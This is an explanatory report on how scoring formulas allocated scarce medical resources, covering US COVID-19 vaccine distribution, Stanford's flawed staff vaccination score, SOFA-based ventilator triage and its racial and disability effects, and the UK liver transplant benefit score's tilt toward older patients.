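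Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar (2022), in *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses*, proved that only one method always avoids this problem. They required that nobody in a lower-priority group get vaccine anywhere while a higher-priority group is still short somewhere, and that people in the same group have the same chance of vaccination wherever they live. Under the first condition, the planner must fill the groups in order across the whole country, which fixes how many doses each group gets in total. Under the second, the planner must divide each group's doses among the states in proportion to how many of its members live in each.

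The European Union bought vaccine centrally and divided it among member countries by population. By the twelfth week of 2021, Hungary had fully vaccinated 99.6% of its health workers, Estonia 66.9% and Denmark 36.8%. Population-based sharing probably explains only part of this gap. Hungary had bought extra vaccine elsewhere, and countries could differ in how quickly they gave out doses and whom they vaccinated first.

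The researchers acknowledge that their method has the drawback of sending more vaccine to places that already have more health workers per person. Emanuel raised the same objection to counting health workers when dividing vaccine between countries. The objection is weaker between US states, where differences in wealth are smaller, but a rural state with few doctors would still get fewer of the first doses. The method also depends on the priority groups being right. *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols* (Parker, Persad and Peek, 2022) argues that the CDC committee defined health workers too broadly. If many of State B's extra health workers rarely saw patients, their longer wait would matter less.

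### Was a simple formula the fairest one?

"We wanted to keep this simple," Azar told reporters. He said officials thought allocating doses by adult population would be fairest and most consistent. It also let states start planning before the CDC committee finished its work. General Gustave Perna, the program's chief operating officer, argued that governors should make the most important decisions because they knew their communities.

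A census count is hard to manipulate, while a state could inflate its number of essential workers by defining the category broadly. But officials did have some information about need. The Department of War's *Tiberius Platform Aids COVID-19 Logistics, Delivery* describes software that could show front-line workers and nursing home residents by ZIP code.

The formula was also less simple for the people who had to use it. In February 2021, a New York Times article republished by San Jose Inside described state officials struggling to plan around varying weekly quotas. Tennessee's immunization team had at first used a paper map covered in sticky notes. Anyone could check how the formula divided the doses, but not the supply estimate it used. Rebecca Weintraub, a Harvard researcher who had studied the states' plans, asked why the government didn't publish its estimation methods and why states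 received different numbers of doses than they expected.

Critics also objected that the population-based method ignored disadvantage. Johnson and Forster (2020), in the Associated Press report *Vaccine rollout could ease crisis, but who gets it first?*, quote the ethicist Harald Schmidt, who pointed out that vulnerable people would face more rationing in states with more of them. In October, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had suggested holding back 10% of the supply for states with larger disadvantaged populations, a simple kind of reserve system. The Associated Press and Schmidt's team estimated that this would reach 12.3 million more vulnerable people in the early phases than the population-based method, assuming that states got the extra doses to vulnerable people.

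In January 2021, the federal government announced a new way to divide doses among states. WNYC's *Trump Administration Urges States To Open COVID-19 Vaccination To Everyone Over 65* reported that within two weeks, each state's share would depend on its number of people over 65 and how quickly it was vaccinating. Rewarding speed would encourage states to use their doses, but could penalize a state that was slow because it had too few nurses. The February article describes the government as still dividing doses by adult population, so the change seems not to have taken effect.

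### How states measured disadvantage

Many states made their own adjustments. *Disadvantage Indices Deployed to Promote Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Srivastava, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 37 states were using disadvantage indices by the end of March 2021. These indices combine measures such as income, education and housing quality into one ranking of neighbourhoods. States could use the ranking to send extra doses to disadvantaged areas, choose vaccination sites or plan outreach.

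The researchers found eight indices and compared the four that had public methods and data:

| Index | Variables | How it weights them | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Vulnerability Index | 15 | Equally | Disaster response |
| Area Deprivation Index | 17 | By a statistical analysis of how they vary together | Research and health policy |
| California Healthy Places Index | 24 | To match life expectancy as closely as possible | Comparing local conditions |
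| COVID-19 Community Vulnerability Index | 40 | Equally | Pandemic response |

Weighting every variable equally gives more influence to the topics with the most variables. If an index has four variables about housing and one about income, housing counts four times as much as income. The most widely used index, the Social Vulnerability Index, includes minority status and language among its main topics, while the Area Deprivation Index covers only income, education, employment and housing. Two states using different indexes could therefore both promise priority for disadvantaged areas but choose different neighbourhoods.

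The size of the areas used to target doses also affects who gets them. Suppose a ZIP code contains two equally large neighbourhoods that score 0.9 and 0.3 on an index where 1 is the most vulnerable. Their average is 0.6, so if extra doses go only to areas above 0.75, the more vulnerable neighbourhood gets none. The ACLU of Southern California raised this problem when California decided to target ZIP codes instead of census tracts, which are smaller, though it praised the state for being open about the decision. Latinx people made up 53% of the population in the tracts that the plan might leave out, compared with about 38% statewide.

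Tennessee reserved 10% of its doses and used the Social Vulnerability Index to decide where to send them. By February 2021, it had sent extra vaccine to 35 counties. One was Haywood County, where about 51% of residents were African American and the COVID-19 death rate was more than twice the state average.

The evidence that states adopted the indices is stronger than the evidence that the indices changed who got vaccinated. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the indices benefited vulnerable communities, but didn't measure the trade-offs or determine which index worked best. A state that used an index only to plan its outreach may not have changed where any doses went.

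### Stanford's vaccination score

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to choose the first 5,000 staff for vaccination. The list included only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training who often treated COVID-19 patients directly. It also included some senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

The formula gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, and those with the highest scores went first. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) and BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) describe a slide that listed its parts:

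- Age, with points for the youngest employees (around 25 and under) and the oldest (around 65 and over).
- Job, based on how common COVID-19 was in the employee's role and department, the percentage of tests that were positive, and the role's share of all the tests Stanford had collected.
- Guidelines from the California Department of Public Health.

Residents scored poorly on the first two parts. Most are in their late twenties or early thirties, so they were too old for one set of age points and too young for the other. They also rotate between units, so they had no assigned location to enter in the formula. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) reports that, according to an email among residents, this gave them zero points.

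The news reports don't give the points for each part, but invented ones can show how the two problems combined. Suppose each part is worth up to 1 point:

| | Senior doctor, 66, working from home | Resident, 29, no location on file | Resident, 29, COVID-19 ward on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| State guidelines | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

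Filling in the missing location nearly triples the resident's score, but the senior doctor still goes first unless the job part has a weight above 2.5. If the location is blank, the resident scores zero on the job part, so raising its weight would only put the resident further behind.

The senior doctor's 0.5 reflects another problem. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) reports that the formula seems to have used the exposure expected from people's usual jobs instead of their actual exposure during the pandemic. A clinician who normally saw patients in the hospital could score as high-risk while seeing them by video. The share of all tests is also an odd measure, since a large group of staff will tend to have more tests than a small one facing the same danger.

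The small first shipment made the result worse. Mary Leonard, who chaired Stanford's pediatrics department, wrote that the formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses. Leaders had not realized that almost none would be included when the supply was halved to 5,000.

### Who knew about the fault?

Accounts differ on what Stanford's leaders knew. The council of chief residents wrote in a letter on Thursday, 17 December, that it understood someone had identified the error on Tuesday, and that leaders had decided not to revise the plan before releasing it. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) made the dispute public the next day, when residents protested at the hospital.

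Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether leaders had known of an error in the formula before the lists went out. He said the lists were drafts for review that people had published and treated as final, and that Stanford began correcting the problem on Thursday morning. Both accounts could be partly true if someone noticed the problem on Tuesday but the people in charge didn't understand how serious it was. But Palo Alto Online reported an allegation that residents contacted the vaccine task force and it left the list unchanged.

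Stanford apologized and dropped the formula. Department heads drew up lists of the people at highest risk, and by Monday night the hospital had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows. The new method still used age and health but put more emphasis on where people worked, with emergency rooms, intensive care and COVID-19 units in the highest of three levels.

Other hospitals avoided this problem. At UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco, for example, a group of doctors, administrators and ethics experts put everyone who worked in the highest-risk areas, including janitors, in one priority group, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there were nurses and medical residents.

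Providence Health, a large hospital system, also used a score. It asked its more than 200,000 employees and contractors about their roles and where they worked, then invited those at highest risk to be vaccinated first. Its rollout went more smoothly than Stanford's, which suggests that Stanford's problems came more from what its score counted and left blank than from using a score at all.

### Fewer deaths or fewer infections?

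Sehgal also argued that different weights would serve different goals. A hospital that gives more weight to the risk of severe illness will favour older staff, while one that gives more weight to contact with COVID-19 patients will favour the staff who have the most contact with them. Epidemiologists faced a similar choice when deciding which age groups in the general population to vaccinate first.

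Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021), in *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, compared the results of pursuing several goals. Their model simulated a year of the epidemic, using data on how often different age groups meet, how easily they catch the virus and how likely they are to die from it. They tested giving priority to people under 20, adults aged 20–49, all adults, adults over 60, or no age group. In the main scenarios, the vaccine was 90% effective, also blocked transmission, and reached 0.2% of the population each day.

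The best group to vaccinate first depended on both the goal and the speed of the epidemic. The table gives the results for the United States, where *R* is the average number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune:

| Goal | Slow spread (*R* = 1.15) | Faster spread (*R* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest infections | Ages 20–49 | Ages 20–49 |
| Fewest deaths | Ages 20–49 | Over 60 |
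| Fewest years of life lost | Ages 20–49 | Over 60 |

Adults under 50 spread the virus most, so vaccinating them protects others indirectly. Whether this saves more lives than protecting older people directly depends on how soon it can stop the epidemic from growing. In the simplest epidemic models, growth stops once a share 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune. When *R* is 1.15, that share is 13%, which a rollout to 0.2% of the population a day could reach in about 65 days. When *R* is 1.5, the share is 33% and takes about 167 days to reach, during which many unvaccinated older people could catch the virus.

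The goals of saving lives and saving years of life both favour older people, even though they have fewer years left, because the risk of death rises so steeply with age. If an infected 75-year-old is 100 times as likely to die as a 35-year-old but has a quarter as many years to lose, preventing the older person's infection saves 25 times as many years on average.

Vaccinating older people first prevented more deaths than vaccinating younger adults first if the vaccine blocked half of transmission or less. When vaccinating younger adults first did prevent more deaths, the advantage was small once there was enough vaccine for a quarter of the population. Bubar and colleagues therefore concluded that putting older people first was the safer way to reduce deaths. The ranking of strategies by years of life saved also varied more across the countries they studied when the virus spread slowly.

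The model divided people only by age and allocated the doses left after front-line health workers had received theirs. It also assumed that people met as often as they had before the pandemic. Stanford gave priority to older staff among health workers, some of whom were at home while others were treating infected patients. A 66-year-old doctor working from home would be more likely than a young resident to die if infected, but much less likely to catch the virus at work.

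## What did ventilator triage scores assume, and whom did they disadvantage?

The vaccine formulas mostly determined how long people waited, but a patient with failing lungs who can't get a ventilator may die the same day. Many American states and hospital systems have plans for such a shortage, known as crisis standards of care. Most aim to save as many lives as possible, so they require a numerical estimate of each patient's chance of survival, usually based on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA).

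A patient gets 0 to 4 SOFA points for each of six measures: oxygen in the blood, blood pressure, consciousness, platelets (which help blood clot), bilirubin (a sign of liver trouble) and creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove). The total runs from 0 to 24, and patients with the lowest totals get ventilators first. A European working group developed the score in 1994 for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) quotes the group's warning that the purpose was "not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications".

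### Cut-offs, extra points and exclusions

Most plans sort patients into tiers. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, compared three widely imitated systems:

| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
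| Fourth | 12 or more | – | 15 or more |

A patient with a score of 7 is in the top tier in New York but the second in Pennsylvania. When Miller and colleagues applied the cut-offs to 111,885 intensive care stays, 68% fell into Pennsylvania's top tier, 83% into New York's and 88% into Maryland's. In a severe shortage, hospitals would therefore have to use the tie-breaking rule in many cases. New York breaks ties by lottery, according to the simulation study *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (2024).

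Some plans add points for other illnesses. Maryland's assigns 1 to 4 points across the four SOFA tiers, then adds 3 for a condition likely to cause death within a year. A patient with a SOFA score of 5 and metastatic cancer gets 4 points and ranks behind a patient who has a score of 13 but no such illness and gets 3 points. In Miller and colleagues' data, about 44% of patients with scores of 12 to 14 died in hospital, compared with 6% of those with 8 or less. The cancer patient's risk may be well above 6% but could still be far below 44%. If so, the plan favors the patient less likely to survive the hospital stay because that patient might live longer afterward.

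That puts a weight on life-years, although many planners said they didn't want one. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021) reports that maximizing life-years was widely rejected because it would probably discriminate against disabled people, older people and marginalized racial groups.

Triage plans also contain rules that override the score, which Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list plan by plan in *Simulating crisis triage*. New York's plan puts patients with certain severe burns or brain injuries in the lowest category whatever their SOFA score. A Canadian plan does the same to frail people aged 80 or over, and Pennsylvania's plan gives some priority to workers in essential jobs. These details change which patients go without a ventilator. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical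 Ventilators* (2020) applied two prominent American rules to the same intensive care admissions. One gave the lowest priority to 4.3% of patients and the other to 8.9%, and they picked out substantially different people.

### Which principles does a SOFA ranking leave out?

"There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation," wrote Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*. They assessed eight simple principles and recommended which ones an allocation system should include:

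| Principle | Their recommendation | Role in a ranking by SOFA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Include | At most a tie-breaker |
| First come, first served | Exclude | None |
| Sickest first | Exclude | Reversed |
| Youngest first | Include | None |
| Save the most lives | Include | The stated aim |
| Save the most life-years | Include | None |
| Instrumental value (priority for people who can help save others) | Include in some emergencies | None |
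| Reciprocity (priority for past sacrifice) | Include only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses | None |

Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who could live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who could each live another 10. Saving the three would save more lives, but saving the 20-year-old would save 60 life-years rather than 30. Persad and colleagues think both considerations matter and that no single principle is enough. Their proposal, the complete lives system, gives priority to younger people who haven't yet lived a full life, and combines this with prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and instrumental value.

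Ranking patients by their chance of survival doesn't necessarily save the most lives, which a planner could argue is the one principle almost everyone accepts. If one patient needs a ventilator for 20 days and four others need it for five days each, the same machine could save one person or four. SOFA doesn't estimate how long a patient will need the machine, though a planner could also argue that a doctor in an overwhelmed hospital needs a simple rule.

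### How well does SOFA predict who will die?

Researchers often test a triage score by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Sherak and colleagues calculated SOFA scores for 2,648 COVID-19 patients at Yale New Haven Health, a Connecticut hospital system, and for 75,601 intensive care patients from before the pandemic. SOFA did fairly well for the earlier patients, with an AUC of 0.74, against 0.63 for age alone. For the COVID-19 patients, age did better, with an AUC of 0.80, against 0.68 for SOFA. Two thirds of the COVID-19 patients with a SOFA score of 6 or more survived, though many plans treated such scores as a sign of poor prospects.

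Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients on life support, 90% of them with COVID-19, at 22 Midwestern hospitals. They built a score from patients at 12 hospitals around Chicago and tested it at 10 around St. Louis. In the St. Louis group, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54 and New York's three tiers had 0.51, barely better than a lottery. SOFA implied death rates of 13% for patients under 40 and 14% for those over 80, but the actual rates were 5% and 31%.

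Their alternative adds 0.26 points for each year of age above 18, or 2.6 points per decade, and raised the AUC to 0.62. It uses age only to predict survival, whereas Persad and colleagues argue that the young have a stronger claim because they have had less life. The effect on older people can be just as large, though, which is a heavy penalty to base on a score that still misorders 38% of pairs. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 12, in New York's last tier, would get 15.1 points and go ahead of an 80-year-old with a SOFA score of 3, who would get 19.1.

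### Did the score disadvantage Black patients?

Black patients could lose priority because their SOFA scores overstated their risk of death, or because the scores accurately reflected the effects of earlier disadvantage. Suppose a score of 5 usually means a 10% risk and a score of 6 means 15%, and Pennsylvania's cut-off falls between them, so patients who score 6 get lower priority. One patient scores 6 only because her creatinine is always a little high, and her real risk is 10%. Correcting her score would help her and also help the plan save more lives. Another patient scores 6 because years of poor medical care have damaged his kidneys, and his risk really is 15%. Moving him forward would mean accepting a slightly lower expected number of survivors, or changing the plan's goal.

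To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether Black patients score higher and also whether they die less often than white patients with the same score. Miller and colleagues, Tolchin and colleagues, and Roy, Showstark and colleagues (2021), in *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, came to different answers:

| | Miller and colleagues | Tolchin and colleagues | Roy and colleagues |
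|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 95,549 in intensive care at 118 hospitals, 2014–15 | 2,320 with COVID-19 at Yale New Haven, 2020 | 2,554 with COVID-19 at Yale New Haven, 2020 |
| Did Black patients score higher than white patients? | No clear difference (median of 4 for both) | Yes: 20% scored 6 or more, against 14% | Yes: 19% scored 6 or more, against 13% |
| Did they die less often at similar scores? | Yes, in the highest and lowest tiers | Not studied | Yes below 6, until adjusted for age and other factors; no clear difference at 6 or above |

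Miller and colleagues compared Black and white patients within the same hospital. In Pennsylvania's top tier, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died. In the third tier, slightly more Black patients died, though that difference could be chance. The kidney measure seems to explain part of the top-tier difference. Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney score, and Black people have higher average creatinine than white people with equally healthy kidneys.

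Miller and colleagues had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by two points to equalize the odds of death among patients who qualified for treatment. In a severe shortage under Pennsylvania's rules, this would have made 2,601 stays newly eligible for care, or 15.6% of all stays by Black patients. They made the adjustment to measure the harm and did not propose it as a rule. Hermsen and colleagues argue that, for legal and political reasons, a triage score can't include race, and that researchers should correct the underlying score instead.

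Tolchin and colleagues found that Black patients had 49% higher odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more, after adjusting for age, sex, weight, insurance and several chronic illnesses. Hispanic patients didn't have higher odds. The researchers considered three explanations: misleading creatinine levels, more severe COVID-19, and later arrival at hospital, perhaps because of past discrimination. They tentatively favoured the last, which would mean the higher scores reflected real illness.

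Roy and colleagues concluded that a SOFA-based plan would have denied Black patients care despite outcomes similar to those of white patients, but their figures support a narrower claim. Black patients died less often overall (11% against 15%), but they were much younger (median age 62 against 75). Among patients who scored below 6, Black patients had about half the odds of death that white patients had, and adjusting for age and other factors removed the difference. Among those who scored 6 or more, whom many plans would give lower priority, the odds were about equal with or without the adjustment. Only 124 Black patients were in that group, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

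The studies disagree partly because they cover different illnesses and different groups of patients. Miller and colleagues looked only at intensive care, while the Yale studies included everyone admitted with COVID-19. The two Yale studies also draw on largely the same patients, so they don't independently confirm each other. Age also contributes to the disagreement. Adjusting for it helps to explain a gap in deaths, but a hospital using a plan without age would make no such adjustment, so the unadjusted comparison is more relevant for judging that plan. Age doesn't explain the whole difference, since Miller and colleagues still found one after adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. In Hermsen and colleagues' Chicago hospitals, SOFA implied that 23.6% of Black patients' episodes on life support would end in death, or 22.7% with age added, but 20.5% actually did.

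Some tests can fail to show when a score overstates Black patients' risk. Sherak and colleagues found that SOFA's AUC was at least as high for Black patients as for white patients. But adding two points to every Black patient's score would leave the AUC among Black patients unchanged while dropping many of them a tier. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) found no significant link between race and priority among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues object that this study didn't report survival within each priority group, so it can't rule out that the score overstated Black patients' risk.

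There is fairly strong evidence that SOFA overstated Black patients' risk in intensive care before the pandemic. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) found the same pattern in a second database. The evidence is weaker for COVID-19. Sherak and colleagues found similar death rates for Black and white Yale patients at scores of 3 and above, which suggests that Black patients' higher scores there mostly reflected higher risk. Correcting the score wouldn't remove a disadvantage that comes from higher risk, but a reserve system could offset some of it by setting ventilators aside for disadvantaged areas.

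### Disability complaints and the removal of age

Disability advocates objected to plans that lowered people's priority because of conditions they had lived with for years. Using SOFA scores can have this effect even if a plan never mentions disability. Someone with chronic kidney disease gets points for high creatinine just as someone with sudden kidney failure does. The test of consciousness includes speech, so a person who has never been able to speak could lose priority.

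In 2020, the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services warned hospitals against denying care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life or judgements of a person's worth based on disability or age. According to the official announcements that Hermsen and colleagues cite, the office closed a complaint against Pennsylvania in April 2020 and one against Tennessee in June, after each state revised its plan to protect disabled people. In May 2021 it helped Arizona change its plan to guard against age and disability discrimination. In a January 2021 conference report, *How to Best Protect People With Diabetes From the Impact of SARS-CoV-2*, the ethicist James Tabery described such changes as nationwide, but warned some plans could still disadvantage people with conditions such as diabetes.

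Many states also removed age from their plans or gave it less weight. Hermsen and colleagues think this was a mistake. They argue that the guidance was never binding, that no court tested it, and that the law on age discrimination allows more exceptions than the laws on race or disability. In their data, leaving out age made predictions worse for young patients and slightly worse for Black patients, who tend to become critically ill at younger ages. Persad, who had argued in 2009 for giving priority to the young, co-wrote the study. The results support using age to predict survival from COVID-19. They don't establish whether older people should get lower priority because of that prediction, and Sherak and colleagues' data on pre-pandemic patients show that age can be the weaker predictor for other illnesses.

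### How often did hospitals use these plans?

Hospitals seem to have used triage scores to ration ventilators very rarely. Tolchin and colleagues write that US hospitals generally didn't activate their triage plans during the pandemic. Yale New Haven approved a plan but never used it, and none of the 22 hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study activated theirs or ran out of ventilators. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in 2021 that no hospital had yet had to deploy its crisis standards. Chrisco, Williams and colleagues (2022) report in *Burn-Specific Triage Guidelines in State-Based Crisis Standards of Care* that several states did implement crisis standards, but a state can do that to relax staffing rules or postpone care without any hospital ranking patients for ventilators. Doctors may also have rationed informally, which a count of activated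 plans would miss.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from applying the rules afterwards to patients who had received treatment. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (2023) did this for 674 patients on ventilators in spring 2020. Under the guideline, nearly one in four would have been denied a ventilator or had theirs withdrawn. Of these patients, 44.4% would have survived with a ventilator, compared with 34.8% of the new patients who received a reallocated one. The guideline might have moved ventilators to patients less likely to survive. The simulation didn't find that it worsened existing health disparities. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, the New York and Maryland rules likewise produced no significant disparities between white, Black and Hispanic patients, though the other rules in that study did. Miller and colleagues measured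 a disadvantage under those two states' cut-offs, but it may therefore not appear in every group of patients.

Walsh and colleagues have since built a larger simulation that uses 2,365 New York patients to compare eight strategies, including a lottery and first come, first served. They published the method in May 2026, with the results to follow.

In October 2025, researchers published an updated score, SOFA-2, which keeps the six organ systems but changes the treatments and thresholds. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (2026) reports that its AUC for death was slightly higher, at 0.79 against 0.77 for the original. A state that adopted SOFA-2 would need to check its cut-offs, because the same patient can have a different total under the new score. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) aimed to test SOFA-2 for the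 kinds of group differences that researchers had reported in the original.

### Moving ventilators between states

Whether a hospital has to rank its patients depends partly on how many ventilators its state has. COVID-19 reached its peak at different times in different places, so a machine could in principle help one state in April and another in May. In *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing*, Mehrotra, Rahimian and colleagues (2020) planned such transfers from 23 March to 31 May 2020, starting with a federal stockpile of 20,000 ventilators. Their model is stochastic, meaning that it plans for many possible levels of demand, each with its own probability. It minimizes the expected value of

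the sum, over all states and days, of max(0, patients who need a ventilator − ventilators available).

The formula measures the shortage in ventilator-days, so ten patients who each lack a ventilator for one day count the same as one patient who lacks one for ten days, although the first shortage could kill ten people. The formula also does not account for how the shortage is spread among places, and neither does a relief program that minimizes total unmet demand.

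States don't have to send everything they aren't using. The model limits each transfer:

ventilators sent ≤ ventilators left − (1 − τ) × initial stock − 1.5 × current patients,

and allows no transfer if the right-hand side is negative. Here τ is the share of its initial stock that a state is willing to lend, counting only machines available for COVID-19. Suppose a state started with 1,000, has received 400 more and has 400 patients. If τ is 0, it sends nothing, although 1,000 machines are idle. If τ is 50%, it can send 150.

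These are the expected shortages in the most severe set of forecasts, in ventilator-days:

| Share of states' ventilators kept for patients without COVID-19 | τ = 0 | τ = 25% | τ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 303 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2,001 | 2,073 | 32 |
| 75% | 28,530 | 26,990 | 24,828 |

(More willingness to share can't make the best plan worse. The rise from 2,001 to 2,073 probably reflects the one-hour limit on computing time, which stopped the program before it had proved either plan the best.)

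Sharing nearly eliminates the shortage in the middle row but reduces it by only 13% in the bottom row. The share of machines kept for other patients affects the shortage much more than sharing does. This estimate also gives those patients first claim on the machines. If hospitals could postpone some of their operations, a planner who set the share at 75% would be putting those operations ahead of COVID-19 patients.

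Mehrotra and colleagues gave every state the same τ and the same safety margin. But states were bidding against each other for new ventilators, and a governor expecting a surge might have refused to lend any. In one worse-than-average case, the model sends New York about 9,100 ventilators and later takes back about 2,100 for use elsewhere. If New York had kept those 2,100, states with later peaks could have run short.

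## Why did the UK's liver allocation score favour older patients?

The UK's score for allocating donated livers has been in regular use since March 2018. It estimates how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one. The score favoured older patients, even though younger people usually have more years to gain, because it counts only the next five years and predicts that younger patients can survive longer without a transplant.

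### How the scheme works

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the UK's liver allocation system, had 781 people on its liver transplant waiting list at the end of March 2025. Before 2018, it offered each liver to transplant centres by region, and doctors there chose a patient according to need. They usually measured need with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a formula based on a few blood tests.

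Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, a program ranks patients across the country and offers each donated liver to a named patient. In its introduction, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant expected the scheme to yield more life-years from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

The scheme covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury. People whose livers have suddenly failed go first, outside the ranking. About half of donor livers come from people who died after their hearts stopped, and the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says doctors at the nearest transplant centre still decide who gets those.

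The program also has a small reserve system, which randomly sends 10% of the livers that reach the non-emergency stage to patients with "variant syndromes", according to NHS Blood and Transplant's October 2025 monitoring report, *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. These syndromes include unbearable itching, which can ruin someone's life without putting them at high risk of dying soon. Waiting time determines these patients' place in the queue.

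For the other 90%, patients compete on the Transplant Benefit Score. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so the ranking can change from one liver to the next. In simplified form,

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant.

Five years is 1,826 days, so a patient with a 50% chance of dying at once and a 50% chance of surviving all five years would have 913 expected days. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer of the liver, and if the surgeons decline it, the offer goes to the next person.

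### What does a five-year count leave out?

Suppose three patients want the same liver and doctors know exactly how long each would live:

| | Patient A, aged 65 | Patient B, aged 30 | Patient C, aged 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years left without a transplant | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Years left with a transplant | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| Lifetime gain | 11 | 39 | 37 |
| Gain within five years | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A and B get the same score, although B would gain 28 more years than A. C would gain 26 more years than A but gets only half A's score, because C would be alive for three of the five years without a transplant.

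Counting somewhat more years wouldn't help C. Over ten years, A would score 9 and C would score 7, because each extra year adds the same amount to both scores as long as both patients would still be alive with a transplant. C would overtake A only if the count ran past 14 years. To predict survival that far ahead, modelers would need to rely on data from people who had transplants long ago, when care was different.

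The scheme's designers set the cap at five years because they lacked longer follow-up data. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and three co-authors criticize this choice and quote a patient group that warned officials in 2015, three years before the launch, that the cap would underestimate what younger patients had to gain.

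The cap also makes expected survival with a transplant nearly irrelevant to the ranking. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so this half of the formula is around four and a half years for most groups. The score is supposed to measure benefit by subtracting each patient's expected survival without a transplant from that figure. But because the figure is nearly the same for most patients, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, the score mostly ranks them by need, or how soon they would die without a transplant.

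### How much difference did age make?

Attia, Webb and colleagues examined the effect of age in a 2024 modelling study, *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*. They took the ages and blood results of patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, and filled in the score's other inputs with representative synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and a UKELD score of at least 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. These are the medians for two age groups:

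| | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD (higher means sicker) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill according to UKELD and the scores used in the United States and by Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs. But the older group's median Transplant Benefit Score was nearly twice as high. Three quarters of the younger patients scored 1,095 or less, while three quarters of the older ones scored 1,116 or more. Almost all of the gap between the medians comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 598 days shorter for the older group. Predicted survival after a transplant was, oddly, longer for the older group, but only by 26 days.

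Some older patients with a UKELD below 49 could score high enough to make an offer likely, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Age could therefore outweigh a very large difference in illness. This doesn't mean that surgeons were giving livers to people who barely needed them, because someone with a UKELD below 49 wouldn't normally be on the list.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest he was exaggerating, but not greatly. The newspaper's investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who found out about the score by accident. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She worked out how it treated younger people using an online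 calculator that a surgeon had built.

In August 2023, the website agediscrimination.info also reported a gap in actual waiting times, with younger patients waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. That comparison doesn't adjust for how ill people were, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of age itself than the modelling study.

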